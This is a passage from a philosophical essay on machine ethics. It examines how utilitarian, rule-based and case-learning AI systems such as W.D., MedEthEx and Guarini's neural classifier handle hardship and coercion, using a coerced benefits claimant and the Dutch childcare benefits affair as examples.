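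That limit is generous because it assumes that every survivor discloses the abuse. If only half do, the other half still go through the examination, and the average before subtracting the harm done by the question is 0.7. The question is then worth asking only if it harms each survivor by less than 2. It may also embarrass the 90% of claimants who are not survivors. Even with full disclosure, a harm of 0.4 to every claimant would cancel the gain. The agency might do better to let anyone decline the examination without giving a reason.

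*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes this problem in general terms. It models a moral situation as a network whose points are people or other things that matter morally, with a link between two points when one directly affects the other. A program with limited resources has to merge some points into groups, and in this model it must then treat everyone in a group identically at every step. If survivors and other claimants form one group, the program can examine either all of them or none. Kanwal and colleagues call the number of points and links the "breadth" of the program's picture.

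The programmers could increase the breadth by splitting the group, and a utilitarian would want them to, provided that the benefit outweighs the burden of finding out who belongs in which group. So far this is a limit of the program. But if nobody can identify the survivors and nobody can decline, a utilitarian who knows about their distress will still examine everyone. Among every ten claimants, nine gain 1 and one loses 4, for a net gain of 5. Someone who thinks it wrong to impose this on the survivor for the sake of the other nine disagrees with utilitarianism itself. Prioritarian weights could reverse the result, but only if the survivor's loss counts for more than 2.25 times as much as the others' gains.

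### People who have learned to want little

All these calculations assume that the system can measure how well people fare. One way is to ask them, but this works badly for people who have adjusted to deprivation. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum both raised this objection to utilitarianism. Sen observed that people in lasting hardship often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what they have a chance of getting. Nussbaum wrote about Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage and seems to have regarded the abuse as painful but part of a woman's lot.

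The objection clearly applies to Jeremy. Suppose the agency has one emergency grant, and Mara and a man who lost his job last month both need it. Mara has had no money of her own for years, and she says going without the grant would be somewhat displeasurable, while the man says it would be very displeasurable. If both feelings are very likely, refusing Mara scores −0.8 and refusing the man scores −1.6. The grant goes to him because Mara is used to hardship and so reports less displeasure.

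Preference utilitarians, who measure welfare by how far people get what they want, face the same difficulty. Reducing Suffering's *machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* recommends their theory for machines because other ethical systems are probably very hard to formalise and much more likely to lead to intuitively bad results. Ease of formalising is a real advantage, but Mara's wants partly result from what her partner has allowed her, and a system that satisfies them as they stand will leave many of the effects of his control in place.

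A consequentialist can reply that this is an argument against a particular measure of welfare. The logarithmic formula does not include how Mara feels about being poor, so her resignation cannot affect it. Sen and Nussbaum proposed assessing capabilities, meaning what a person is actually able to do and be. A system could rank outcomes by whether Mara can spend money, leave the house and sleep without fear, and still be consequentialist. It could also rank them by what she would want if she were informed and safe, but it could only estimate what that would be.

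I think the reply succeeds against the objection as stated, but it creates a new risk.

If Mara says she would rather stay with her partner, a program might discount this as an adaptive preference. She may instead have judged, correctly, that leaving would be dangerous. It would be safer to use facts about her situation as a reason to offer her more help, which she can accept or refuse.

### Blame as a matter of effects

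Watson's mixed feelings about Robert Harris concerned what Harris deserved. An act utilitarian does not count desert separately, so blame and punishment are justified only if they do some good. Act utilitarianism can still explain why some people should be excused. Bentham argued that punishing people who act under an overpowering threat is pointless, because the prospect of a legal penalty will not deter someone who faces something worse immediately. For Mara, a possible fine would not have outweighed a certain beating, so penalising her would cause pain without deterring anyone in her position.

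The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart found a gap in this argument. Even if the penalty could not have deterred Mara, penalising her might deter other people, such as those who would otherwise lie and then pretend they were forced. Suppose that five coerced claimants would each lose 1.6 from a penalty, a total of 8, and that a policy of accepting no excuses prevents false claims that would cause other people a loss of 10. A system that maximises good outcomes would then penalise all five.

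Utilitarians can answer that this leaves out important harms. Victims who expect a penalty will hide the abuse from the agency, and anyone who might one day face a threat has reason to fear such a policy. These harms are real and may well be enough to spare Mara the penalty. But most people think she should be spared because she was not to blame. On the utilitarian argument, she would be spared because penalising people like her is inefficient, and different figures could reverse the decision.

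Anderson and colleagues gave up on Bentham's theory for a related reason. They note that although John Stuart Mill tried to derive justice from utility, ethicists generally still think the theory can permit violations of individual rights, such as killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Anderson and colleagues turned instead to a theory with several duties, including a duty to treat people as they deserve given their past behaviour.

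A consequentialist can also count an undeserved penalty as a bad outcome in itself. If each one counts as −3 on top of the pain it causes, penalising the five coerced claimants has bad outcomes totalling 23 and good outcomes totalling only 10. Mara's past now affects the result directly. But predicting pleasure and pain can't establish which penalties are undeserved or how bad that is, so the programmers would have to bring in a view of excuses from elsewhere. A consequentialist system can therefore give coercion the right effect, but only if it counts something besides welfare.

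Without such an addition, a system concerned only with preventing harm could treat the abuse Harris suffered as a child as a reason to lock him up for longer, when it ought to be a reason for leniency. Childhood abuse raises the risk of later aggression, and a risk score might count it against him in the same way.

### The cost of predicting consequences

Even a system with the right values has to work out what will happen. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this difficulty with the example of a salad bar. If each ingredient tastes good or bad regardless of the others, you can check them one at a time and take the good ones. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious and still taste horrible together. You then have to consider every combination to be sure of the best salad. Thirty ingredients give 1,073,741,823 combinations, and checking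 one a second would take about 34 years.

The agency's options combine in the same way. Sending Mara a letter may be harmless, and so may referring her to a refuge, but a letter that mentions the refuge could get her beaten. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second would need about a second for 30 options, 13 days for 50 and about 37 years for 60, so even a much faster machine could handle only a few more options in the same time.

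Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, draw on Stenseke's work to give two further reasons why consequentialist calculation takes so much computation. Causes are hard to trace when facts are uncertain, and harder still when other agents are involved. Both problems arise in Mara's case, because the worst outcome depends on what her partner decides to do. Reinforcement learning can reduce the computation needed, but Szabo and Modgil warn that its trial and error can be disastrous in morally serious situations. For example, an agency that trained a system on live cases would be imposing penalties on people to learn which ones lead to beatings.

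The main example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. FROBO can save either an unconscious patient in one room or scarce insulin in another. With little time and computing power, it predicts that the blockade will last and that the insulin will save more lives, so it lets the patient die. With a more thorough analysis, FROBO would have found that the blockade was likely to end fairly soon. If it had followed a simple rule to help whoever is in immediate danger, it would have gone to the patient without making any forecast.

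Szabo and Modgil propose weighting each moral theory by how reliable it is in the circumstances. They give the utilitarian assessment of saving the insulin a reliability factor of 0.1, while the assessment of saving the patient keeps its full weight. This is sensible for FROBO, which has a good rule to fall back on, but it could hurt Mara. If the agency's system cannot reliably predict what her partner will do, it will rely more on its rules, and the rule may be that anyone who signs a false claim pays a penalty.

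Stenseke finds that deontology and virtue ethics, not just consequentialism, lead to problems that no computer can solve efficiently, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. Della Foresta argues that a consequentialist machine only needs to do at least as well as a person, and people cannot foresee everything either. He thinks critics who say such a machine would have to be virtually omniscient exaggerate how much information is morally relevant.

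His reply works well against some of the larger estimates of how much data a machine would need. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, suggest that a machine able to reason in any situation might need to store millions of data points about the moral views of each person it could affect. But to decide whether to penalise Mara, the agency needs a few facts about her money, her partner and her post, not her opinions on everything.

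The shortcuts are more worrying. Della Foresta suggests that a machine could favour the features of its immediate environment over past or anticipated ones, and heavily discount distant consequences. In Mara's case, the agency first recovers some money. The beating comes a few steps later, after her partner opens the letter and loses his temper. The best evidence that it will happen is what he has done before, which the shortcut would also play down.

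Kanwal and colleagues show that a program with fixed resources can increase its "depth", the number of steps it follows, only by reducing its breadth. To foresee the beating, the system has to represent Mara's partner separately from the rest of her household and also follow events beyond the arrival of the letter. It could do both if it compared fewer options, perhaps just a letter and a private phone call, but it would still need someone to find out who opens her post.

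## Can a system that follows rules take account of hardship and coercion?

A rule can refer to the past. Under the rule "anyone who signs a false claim pays a penalty, unless someone forced them to sign", the threat against Mara counts directly, whereas a system that only adds up future welfare cannot count the threat itself once she has signed. Rule-based systems therefore start with an advantage in handling coercion, but they lose much of it when someone has to write the rule in terms a program can use and decide whether it applies to Mara.

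### Duties as numbers

When Anderson and colleagues gave up on Bentham, they turned to W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who held that people have several prima facie duties, each of which they should fulfil unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross listed seven: keeping promises, making amends for wrongs, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. Two of these can take account of coercion. The duty to keep promises covers only agreements made voluntarily, and what people deserve depends on their past behaviour and their rights.

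Ross relied on intuition to settle conflicts between duties. Anderson and colleagues objected that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing, and wanted a procedure. Users of their early program W.D., named after Ross, rated how far each action satisfied or violated each duty, from −2 to 2. The program multiplied each rating by a weight for that duty, added up the results and recommended the action with the highest total. When a trainer disagreed, the program adjusted the weights. Rautenbach and Keet describe this approach as treating duties as matters of degree instead of black and white.

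Suppose the agency uses W.D., with three equally weighted duties, to decide on Mara's penalty. The penalty would treat her much less justly than she deserves (−2) and harm her badly (−2), but the money would do some good for Dev, the other claimant (1). The total is −3. Waiving the penalty would treat her as she deserves (2) and change nothing else, so W.D. recommends waiving it. For a claimant who lied out of greed and faces the same hunger, the two justice ratings are swapped. The penalty then scores 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 and waiving it scores −2, so W.D. recommends the penalty. Jeremy, the utilitarian program, would have given the same advice for Mara as for the claimant who lied out of greed.

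W.D. therefore gives the threat moral weight only through a number that the user chose. Anyone who types −2 for justice has already concluded that the threat excuses Mara. A user who thinks she should have gone to the police might type 1 for the penalty and −1 for waiving it, and W.D. would then recommend the penalty, with a score of 0 against −1.

### How MedEthEx scores a frightened refusal

MedEthEx, the team's medical adviser, deals with a single dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. In one training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. In another, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he is free of cancer.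 The ethicists judged that the doctor should accept the first refusal and challenge the second.

| Case and action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious refusal: accept | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Religious refusal: try again | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Denial of cancer: accept | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Denial of cancer: try again | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Anderson and colleagues found that weights like W.D.'s could not express how the duties relate, and these two cases are enough to prove it. In the cancer case, trying again is ahead by 2 on both harm and good and behind by 2 on autonomy, so it wins only if the weights for harm and good together exceed the weight for autonomy. In the religious case, accepting is behind by 4 on both harm and good and ahead by 3 on autonomy, so it wins only if the autonomy weight is more than four-thirds of the other two combined. No positive weights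 meet both conditions.

MedEthEx learns a rule instead of weights. From four training cases, it learned that a doctor should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting the refusal would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in quality of life. With three possible levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, there are only 18 possible cases, and the rule covers them all.

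Say Mara has an infected cut and refuses antibiotics. Her partner has forbidden her to take anything from the clinic, and she is afraid of what he will do if he finds the packet. MedEthEx can take this into account, because it requires a fully autonomous decision to be sufficiently free of outside constraints, such as pressure from other people or lack of money, and of inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear. Mara's fear is rational, so it doesn't count as an inner constraint, but her partner's pressure is an outside one, and the doctor would therefore rate accepting her refusal at 1 for autonomy instead of 2. If the infection would do her some harm and the antibiotics some good, she gets the same ratings as the man who denies that he has cancer, and MedEthEx advises the doctor to try again.

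That advice is reasonable, but the rating doesn't record the reason behind it. Someone who has heard a false rumour about the drug, someone who can't afford it, someone who panics at needles and Mara would all get the same 1. The person who heard the rumour needs the facts, and the person who can't afford the drug needs a cheaper one. Mara already knows the facts, and a doctor who argues with her in front of her partner could put her in danger. She needs to talk to the doctor alone, which isn't one of the program's two options.

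The loss is worse when the treatment matters less. In another training case, a patient refuses medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours that it is unsafe. The ethicists judged that the doctor should accept the refusal, since so little good is at stake. If Mara refuses the same medicine because her partner forbids it, the ratings and advice are the same, though many doctors would think the partner's order mattered far more than the medicine.

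MedEthEx handles adaptive preferences better than Jeremy. In the last training case, a man refuses simple, safe surgery for a large growth on his face. People have rejected him so often because of it that he has resigned himself to being an outcast. The ratings count his resignation as a limit on his autonomy, so the doctor should try again. But the program did not infer this limit itself, since the doctor in the example is already convinced that depression explains the refusal.

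The design also includes an interface that works out the ratings from the user's answers to a fixed series of questions, and designers could easily add "Is anyone putting pressure on the patient?" A checklist that includes this question for every patient may well catch more cases of coercion than a tired doctor would, but it can't catch anything its designers left out. *METHAD*, a later medical advisory system based on the same four principles, represents a case as a network of linked nodes. The network could have a separate node for a partner's threats, but again designers would have to add it.

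Penalties would be harder for this method than treatment refusals. The program can learn a principle only where ethicists already agree about the cases, and Anderson and colleagues chose medicine partly because ethicists agree more there. Mara's plea of duress depends mainly on justice, which they left out of the program's dilemma, noting that people in other fields disagree about what is just.

### What goes into Mara's maxim

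In Kant's ethics, a maxim is the principle a person acts on. Kant held that you should act only on a maxim that you could at the same time will as a universal law. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, programmed this test in Isabelle, software for constructing and checking proofs.

Singh defines a maxim as a combination of circumstances, an act and a goal. For example, a person who is short of money (the circumstances) falsely promises to repay a loan (the act) in order to get money easily (the goal). She wills this maxim if she makes such a promise whenever she is short of money. The program prohibits a maxim if the act would no longer achieve its goal once everyone willed the maxim. It prohibits this one because lenders would stop lending if they knew that everyone short of money made false promises.

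Three different maxims could describe Mara's signature on the false claim.

| Maxim | If everyone adopted it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When I need money, I will sign a false claim to get some. | The agency would stop trusting signatures, and false claims would bring in nothing. | Prohibited |
| When my partner threatens to beat me unless I sign a false claim, I will sign to avoid the beating. | Only people under threat would sign. The agency would still trust most claims, and signing would still prevent the beating. | Permitted |
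| When my name is Mara and the rent is due on a Tuesday, I will sign a false claim to get some money. | Hardly anyone would sign. | Permitted |

The second result seems right and the third is absurd. Philosophers call this problem the tailoring objection, because people can tailor a maxim to pass the test by adding enough detail. Singh's own example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." A threat is morally relevant and a name isn't, but the program can't distinguish relevant circumstances from irrelevant ones, and Singh leaves this problem to future work.

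The program currently receives its maxims ready-made, so whoever writes them largely decides the result. Mara would mention the threat, but a fraud investigator working from the claim form would probably mention only the money.

Choosing the relevant circumstances also takes knowledge of society, because logic alone can't identify them. Singh discusses critics who worry that Kant's test forbids a man to marry a man, since there would be no more children if all men did so. Kantians often reply that the relevant circumstance is that he loves the other man, and everyone could marry for love.

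Kant's murderer at the door is the closest case to Mara's that Singh's program has handled. Bill comes to your house looking for Sara, whom he intends to kill, and you lie and say she is out. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends the lie because Bill must be hiding his purpose, so you are only lying to a liar. Given her assumptions, the program proves that the lie is permissible. But if Bill announces what he intends to do, Korsgaard thinks you should refuse to answer. Her defense of lying doesn't cover Mara, because Mara's partner makes his threat openly and the agency she deceives isn't lying to her. If Mara instead refused to answer her partner, she would be beaten.

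Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, avoids tailoring by leaving circumstances out of the maxim, which states only the act and its purpose. Mara's maxim becomes "I will sign a false claim to avoid a beating." The threat is still part of the purpose, and purposes affect what Olson's logic permits. For example, it permits a surgeon to cut a willing patient to save her life, but forbids killing a rival with a knife to get a job.

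The trouble comes when Olson's procedure makes the maxim universal, turning "I will do this act for this purpose" into "everyone who has this purpose does this act". Practically everyone wants to avoid a beating, so practically everyone would sign false claims, whether or not anyone had threatened them, and the agency would stop paying. If Mara's partner will leave her alone only once the money arrives, signing would no longer protect her, so the logic forbids it. Adding "when my partner threatens me" to the maxim would solve this, because then only threatened people would sign. But the design rules out such additions to stop cheats from tailoring their maxims, so it can also forbid what Mara does. Missing facts may hurt her too, because Olson's logic treats any maxim that it can't prove permissible as impermissible.

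Olson accepts that the description of the act also matters. A program might permit a murder if someone described it as destroying a collection of cells, which is true but omits what matters morally. Olson concludes that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgment. The agency faces the same difficulty with its maxim, since "penalise people who sign false claims" and "penalise people who sign false claims under threat" may not both pass.

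### Rules with exceptions

People usually state rules with exceptions in mind, which ordinary logic handles badly. If everyone who signs a false claim must pay a penalty and nobody who signs under threat may be penalised, Mara's case produces a contradiction. Default logic avoids this by using rules that hold unless something defeats them. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), the philosopher John Horty treats such rules as reasons and ranks them by priority.

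For Mara, the agency could use two defaults:

- Default A: if someone signed a false claim, penalise her.
- Default B: if someone signed a false claim under threat, do not penalise her.
- Default B has priority over default A.

The facts are that Mara signed a false claim and that she signed it under threat. The derivation is short:

1. The conditions of both defaults are true, so both apply.
2. Their conclusions conflict.
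3. Default B has priority, so it defeats default A.
4. Nothing defeats default B, so the agency should not penalise her.

Without the fact about the threat, only default A would apply and Mara would pay. In ordinary logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion, but here it does. In the logic that Singh uses, a new fact can also remove an obligation.

Horty also allows one rule to cancel another without recommending the opposite. Suppose Mara sent the claim on Monday and her partner first threatened her about it on Tuesday. A further rule could cancel default B for any threat that came after the signature, so that default A applied again. Such a rule represents the connection between the threat and the act, which a box for domestic abuse leaves out. Cancelling rules in this way also helps rule-based systems accommodate holism about reasons, the view that a fact can count for an action in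 one case and against it, or not at all, in another.

An exception to a rule is useless if the machine can't get the information that would trigger it. Luthra discusses a car with an anti-alcohol lock, which won't start until the driver passes a breath test. A couple have been drinking, an argument turns violent, and the woman tries to escape in the car but can't start it. A programmer could easily write an exception for people fleeing violence, but the lock only measures alcohol on the breath. An emergency button would let her drive away, but any drunk driver could use it too.

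### Combinations, judgment and missing culprits

Each yes-or-no circumstance that a system considers doubles the number of possible cases. Ten circumstances, such as whether there was a threat and whether the claimant had money of her own, give 1,024 cases, and twenty give 1,048,576. An ethicist who spent 15 minutes on each case would need 256 hours for ten circumstances and about 150 years of full-time work for twenty.

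One rule can cover many combinations, which weakens this objection. For example, "Do not penalise anyone who signed under threat" settles 512 of the 1,024. The harder problem is that circumstances affect each other. A threat may excuse Mara, but perhaps not if it was trivial, or if she could safely have told the agency the truth the next day and chose not to. Ten circumstances form 45 pairs, and any pair might need its own exception.

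Programmers will miss some cases of hardship and coercion, and the program still has to do something when one comes up. MedEthEx extends what it has learned to similar cases until someone finds a counterexample. This is a sensible way to develop a medical adviser in a laboratory, but in a benefits agency, a woman might pay a penalty she should never have received before anyone finds the counterexample.

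Adding rules does not remove the need to interpret the words in them. Even a seemingly factual condition such as "signed under threat" requires judgment. If Mara's partner only said "You know what happens when you annoy me" and put a pen in her hand, someone has to decide whether that was a threat. Rautenbach and Keet describe a system that works out whether a company should erase someone's data. One of its yes-or-no inputs is whether the company processed the data unlawfully, which is what the lawyers would argue about. They conclude that such systems work only where people have already set out rules that are easy to evaluate.

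They also contrast a simple ban on false witness with a duty to be truthful unless the truth will cause significant harm. The second rule would be fairer to Mara but harder to program, because a machine needs a way to determine which harms are significant.

Sandy, the single mother in Young's example, faces homelessness although her landlord, the developer and the letting agent have all behaved acceptably. A program that checks everyone's conduct against the usual rules would find no violation. This is partly because of which rules it checks, since deontologists also recognise duties to help. Olson derives one from Kant's test, arguing that everyone needs help at some point, if only in infancy, so nobody can consistently will a world in which people never help each other.

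But Kantians call this an imperfect duty, which requires people to help sometimes and to some extent. It does not settle who should help Sandy or how many flats the city should build. A legislature could make the duty more definite by requiring the city to house evicted families within 60 days. The program could then report that the city had violated the rule, but only because people had already recognised the injustice and written a rule about it.

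### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, a rule with no effective exception for hardship ruined many families. The tax authority paid working parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and later checked whether they were entitled to it. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their whole share, the authority often decided they were entitled to nothing and demanded the full advance back. Other problems with the paperwork could have the same result.

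Suppose a year of childcare cost €13,500. The state advanced €12,000, and the mother could prove that she had paid only €1,000 of the remaining €1,500. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay the full €12,000. A proportionate rule might cover the state's original share of the €13,000 she could account for, and she would repay about €444.

For years the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted this as what the law required. In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee published a report whose title translates as *Unprecedented Injustice*. The committee blamed parliament and the government for a harsh law that left too little room for individual circumstances, and it also criticised the tax authority and the courts. Lawyers and philosophers use the term formalism for deciding by the stated rule and setting aside fairness in the individual case, and researchers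 have looked for the same habit in language models.

Parents on low incomes received larger advances towards the same costs, so they faced larger repayment demands, with less money to meet them. The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 on 232 families who had lost their benefit after the authority suspected fraud at their childminding agency. The authority also refused an affordable repayment plan to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. The affair eventually affected tens of thousands of parents.

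Software played a smaller part than the affair's reputation suggests. The tax authority used a statistical model to pick out risky applications, which staff then examined. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether applicants were Dutch citizens as a risk indicator, and concluded that this was discriminatory.

The model influenced whom the staff checked, while the law and the way officials and judges read it determined how much people had to repay. If the authority had chosen people at random, a mother with a €500 gap in her records would still have owed €12,000 once she was checked. If the law had been proportionate and the model unchanged, foreign parents would still have faced unfair suspicion, but a small mistake would have cost them hundreds of euros instead of thousands. The affair is therefore poor evidence that a rule-based program has to be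 harsh. A programmer could easily have written one that calculated proportionate repayments, but its results would have been unlawful under the reading of the law that the courts then accepted.

In October 2019 the Council of State changed its reading and allowed the authority to reduce disproportionate demands. Parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law in 2020. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the state offered affected parents at least €30,000 each. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that a similar scandal could still happen.

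### Writing a hardship clause

Defenders of rules can cite the reform as support, since parliament found that an exception was missing and wrote one. In default logic, the exception would be one more default, which reduces the repayment if paying in full would cause hardship out of proportion to the fault. It would have priority over the default that requires full repayment.

The line is short because it leaves whoever applies it to decide what counts as "out of proportion". A programmer could replace those words with a threshold, such as a household income below £1,000 a month. But Mara's partner earns more than that and keeps most of it, so the program would miss her hardship.

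A better rule would specify when the program should stop. If a claimant mentions a threat, or says that someone else controls her money, the program would send the file to a caseworker without making a decision. Anderson and colleagues count the ability to pass difficult decisions to a person as an advantage of ethical advisers. The program would only have to detect that coercion might be involved, which is much easier than judging whether it excuses Mara.

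This would take up staff time, and some claimants would invent threats. But an unnecessary review takes the agency perhaps an hour, while a wrong penalty could leave Mara without food. The greater weakness is that she has to mention the threat. If her partner watches her fill in the form, she may leave the comments blank, and the program will apply the ordinary rule.

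## Does learning from cases or weighing reasons handle circumstances better?

A rule can make an exception for coercion only if someone has written one. People often make allowances for coercion without a written exception. A caseworker may remember a claimant whose husband dictated her forms and see that Mara's case is similar, even though the regulations mention neither husbands nor dictation. Some researchers have tried to build machines that work more like this, either by learning from cases or by weighing the reasons for and against an action. *Moral Artifacts* (You, 2019) suggests that this may suit machine ethics better than fitting every case under a principle. Only two systems in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey worked from particular cases alone.

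### Dancy and the £500 payment

Jonathan Dancy gives the best-known philosophical defence of judging without principles. He starts from holism about reasons, the idea that the same fact can count differently in different cases. Suppose the agency owes Mara £500, and paying today would put the money in her bank account. Normally that is a reason to pay, because she could buy food. It is no reason to pay if her partner empties the account whenever money arrives, and it is a reason not to pay if he would spend the money on drink and then beat her.

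Dancy allows that a fact can have a default direction. Money in a poor woman's account is usually a good thing, and anyone who thinks otherwise in a particular case has to explain why. But he doubts that anyone can state in advance everything that might cancel or reverse the default. He therefore defends moral particularism, which *Moral particularism and the role of imaginary cases* (2016) defines as the view that there are few or no true moral principles and that competent judgment doesn't need them. According to Marrone's *A particularistic moral mind* (2021), a critical study of Dancy, the person who acts morally on this view is not someone who has moral principles. Dancy still thinks that moral questions have right answers and that people can find them without principles.

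Generalists, who think principles are essential, reply that the example shows only that the principle was carelessly worded. The agency should have said "pay claimants promptly, unless someone else controls the account". That would wrongly delay payments to a bedridden woman whose daughter does her banking, so the agency adds "against the claimant's interests" to the end. Whatever exception a particularist finds, a generalist can write it into the principle. Holism doesn't prevent this, because a principle can specify when a fact counts in favour and when it counts against.

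A particularist can answer that the list of exceptions may never end, and that whoever recognises the next exception is already judging without the principle. This is a strong answer if the aim is to describe how good caseworkers think. For a programmer, whether a complete principle exists matters less than whether it is short enough to write down, since a principle with a million exceptions could be true but useless to an agency. The philosopher Guarini has done the most to connect this dispute with actual programs, in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013) and related work on the same network. He calls a list of conditions "surveyable" if it is short enough for someone to use as a premise in practical reasoning.

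### A weaker kind of principle

Guarini defends contributory standards, which claim less than total ones. A total standard, such as "killing is wrong" with no exceptions, settles every case it covers. Under a contributory standard, a fact counts for or against an act, but other facts can outweigh it. In the version he prefers, the fact always counts in the same direction, but its strength can vary. For instance, planning may make a bank robber's killings worse, while careful planning in a defensive war may make killing less bad because it keeps the killing under control. Similarly, when a woman kills a violent husband in his sleep, her planning could be a sign of cold blood or of knowing that she would lose an open fight.

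He uses three versions of a story to argue that a fact can go on counting after something outweighs it. A large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping the people behind him. In the first version, they can escape only by killing him. In the second, they have to wound him gravely, and in the third, they only have to ask him to wriggle. Killing him seems much more like wounding him than like asking him to wriggle. If saving many lives completely cancelled the badness of killing him, the first version would contain nothing bad and should resemble the third. The killing must therefore still count against the action, even if the action is permissible overall.

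This argument explains Mara's case well. The threat may outweigh the wrong of signing a false claim without cancelling it, which could explain why she should pay no penalty but might still owe the money back. The argument is less convincing for facts like the £500 payment, which do seem to count for an act in some cases and against it in others. Guarini can accommodate some of these changes by adding conditions under which a fact counts, provided the list of conditions is short enough to survey. So he and Dancy disagree partly about how long such lists are, and thought experiments like the cave case can't settle that.

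### Teaching a network about Jack and Jill

Critics asked Dancy how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles. He suggested that artificial neural networks might show how. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between a network's simple units until the network gives the desired outputs, so nobody has to program a moral rule into it.

Guarini tested the suggestion with a network he calls the Moral Case Classifier. In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. A case can also include one or more of six motives and eight consequences. For example, "Jill kills Jack to make money" is impermissible, while killing in self-defence and to defend the innocent, with many innocent lives saved, is permissible.

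The network receives a case one phrase at a time, with each phrase encoded as a string of numbers. It has eight input units, 24 hidden units that combine the information, and 24 more that store the previous result while the next phrase comes in. A single output unit gives 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Training went much better when he gave the network a verdict for each part of a case as well as for the whole, and some versions couldn't learn the cases at all without the verdicts on the parts.

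Guarini reports the results in most detail for cases about escaping an imposed burden, which come from Judith Thomson's work on abortion. Thomson imagined that you wake up connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Most people think you may disconnect yourself. Thomson compared this with pregnancy after rape, where one person has also been forced to keep another alive. Guarini's training cases reflect the views of someone who accepts the judgment about the violinist but rejects abortion. In these cases, allowing someone to die to escape a burden is permissible, but killing for the same reason is not. The network gave the intended verdict in all 33 test cases of each kind.

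That is perfect agreement on 66 cases, but it is agreement with Guarini's labels. It is no evidence that the labels are morally right.

Guarini tested whether the network had learned separately about killing and about escaping a burden, or had learned only a verdict for the combination. He gave it the bare case "Jill kills Jack", although every training case had included a motive or a consequence, and the output was "impermissible". He then replaced the killing with a meaningless phrase and kept the escape from a burden, and the output was "permissible". So killing seemed to move the network toward "impermissible" and escaping a burden toward "permissible".

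Guarini also treated the values of the network's 24 hidden units as coordinates, so that cases the network handled similarly would lie close together. In one case, Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden and avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this case as impermissible, but it lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, by a measure that allows for how widely each group is spread. Guarini compares this to someone who opposes abortion after rape, hears about the violinist and feels the force of the comparison before changing their mind.

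Dancy suggested that networks could learn without principles. Guarini concludes that his network is easier to understand if contributory standards are implicit in its connections. A system that stored every case as an indivisible whole would be a huge lookup table, with nothing to carry over to a new case. Guarini's earlier paper *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* raises a related doubt about whether Dancy can explain why some cases resemble each other more than others.

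Guarini is right that learning without explicit rules does not show that principles play no role. The experiment is weaker evidence for the further claim that moral reasons work like contributory standards, because he chose the phrases and the verdicts. If he weighed self-defence against killing when he labelled the cases, a well-trained network would reproduce that weighing. A particularist could also say that a pattern in the network's connections only summarises past verdicts, and that the next case might not fit it.

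For someone with Mara's history, the format of the cases is a bigger problem than the theory of reasons. Suppose Jack has beaten Jill for ten years and she kills him. The format records motives and consequences but not the ten years of beatings. Whoever enters the case could record her motive as "self-defence", which favours a verdict of permissible, or "revenge", which favours impermissible, and that choice may decide the verdict. Guarini describes the classifier as crude and toy-like. It also gives no reasons for its verdicts, so Jill would have no explanation to challenge.

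### Hal, Carla and the price of insulin

Another approach is to state the competing reasons explicitly. Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon, who study computer models of argument, have used the case of Hal and Carla. Hal is diabetic and loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He will die without more, so he goes to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic, and takes some of hers while she is out. The questions are whether he may do this and whether he has to compensate her.

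In value-based argumentation, each argument promotes a value, and some arguments attack others. Audiences rank the values differently. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the value behind the attacked argument above the value behind the attacker. Facts outrank every value, since caring about something doesn't make a false claim true. A small version of the debate could contain these arguments:

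| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Need: Hal may take the insulin, because he will die without it. | Life | Ownership |
| Ownership: Hal may not take it, because it belongs to Carla. | Property | Need |
| Repayment: Hal will pay Carla back, which respects her ownership. | Property | Ownership |
| Poverty: Hal has no money to pay her back. | Fact | Repayment |

An audience that puts life above property lets Hal take the insulin whether he is rich or poor, because Need defeats Ownership. For an audience that puts property above life, the result depends on his money. If he can pay, the Poverty argument drops out. Repayment then defeats Ownership, since both rest on property, and Need survives. If he can't pay, the steps are:

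1. Poverty is a fact, so it defeats Repayment.
2. Need still attacks Ownership, but the attack fails because this audience ranks property above life.
3. Ownership therefore stands and defeats Need, and Hal may not take the insulin.

An ordering of values that doesn't mention wealth would let a rich man live and require a poor man to die. Many people would take that as a good reason to reject the ordering, and the diagram clearly shows where the result comes from.

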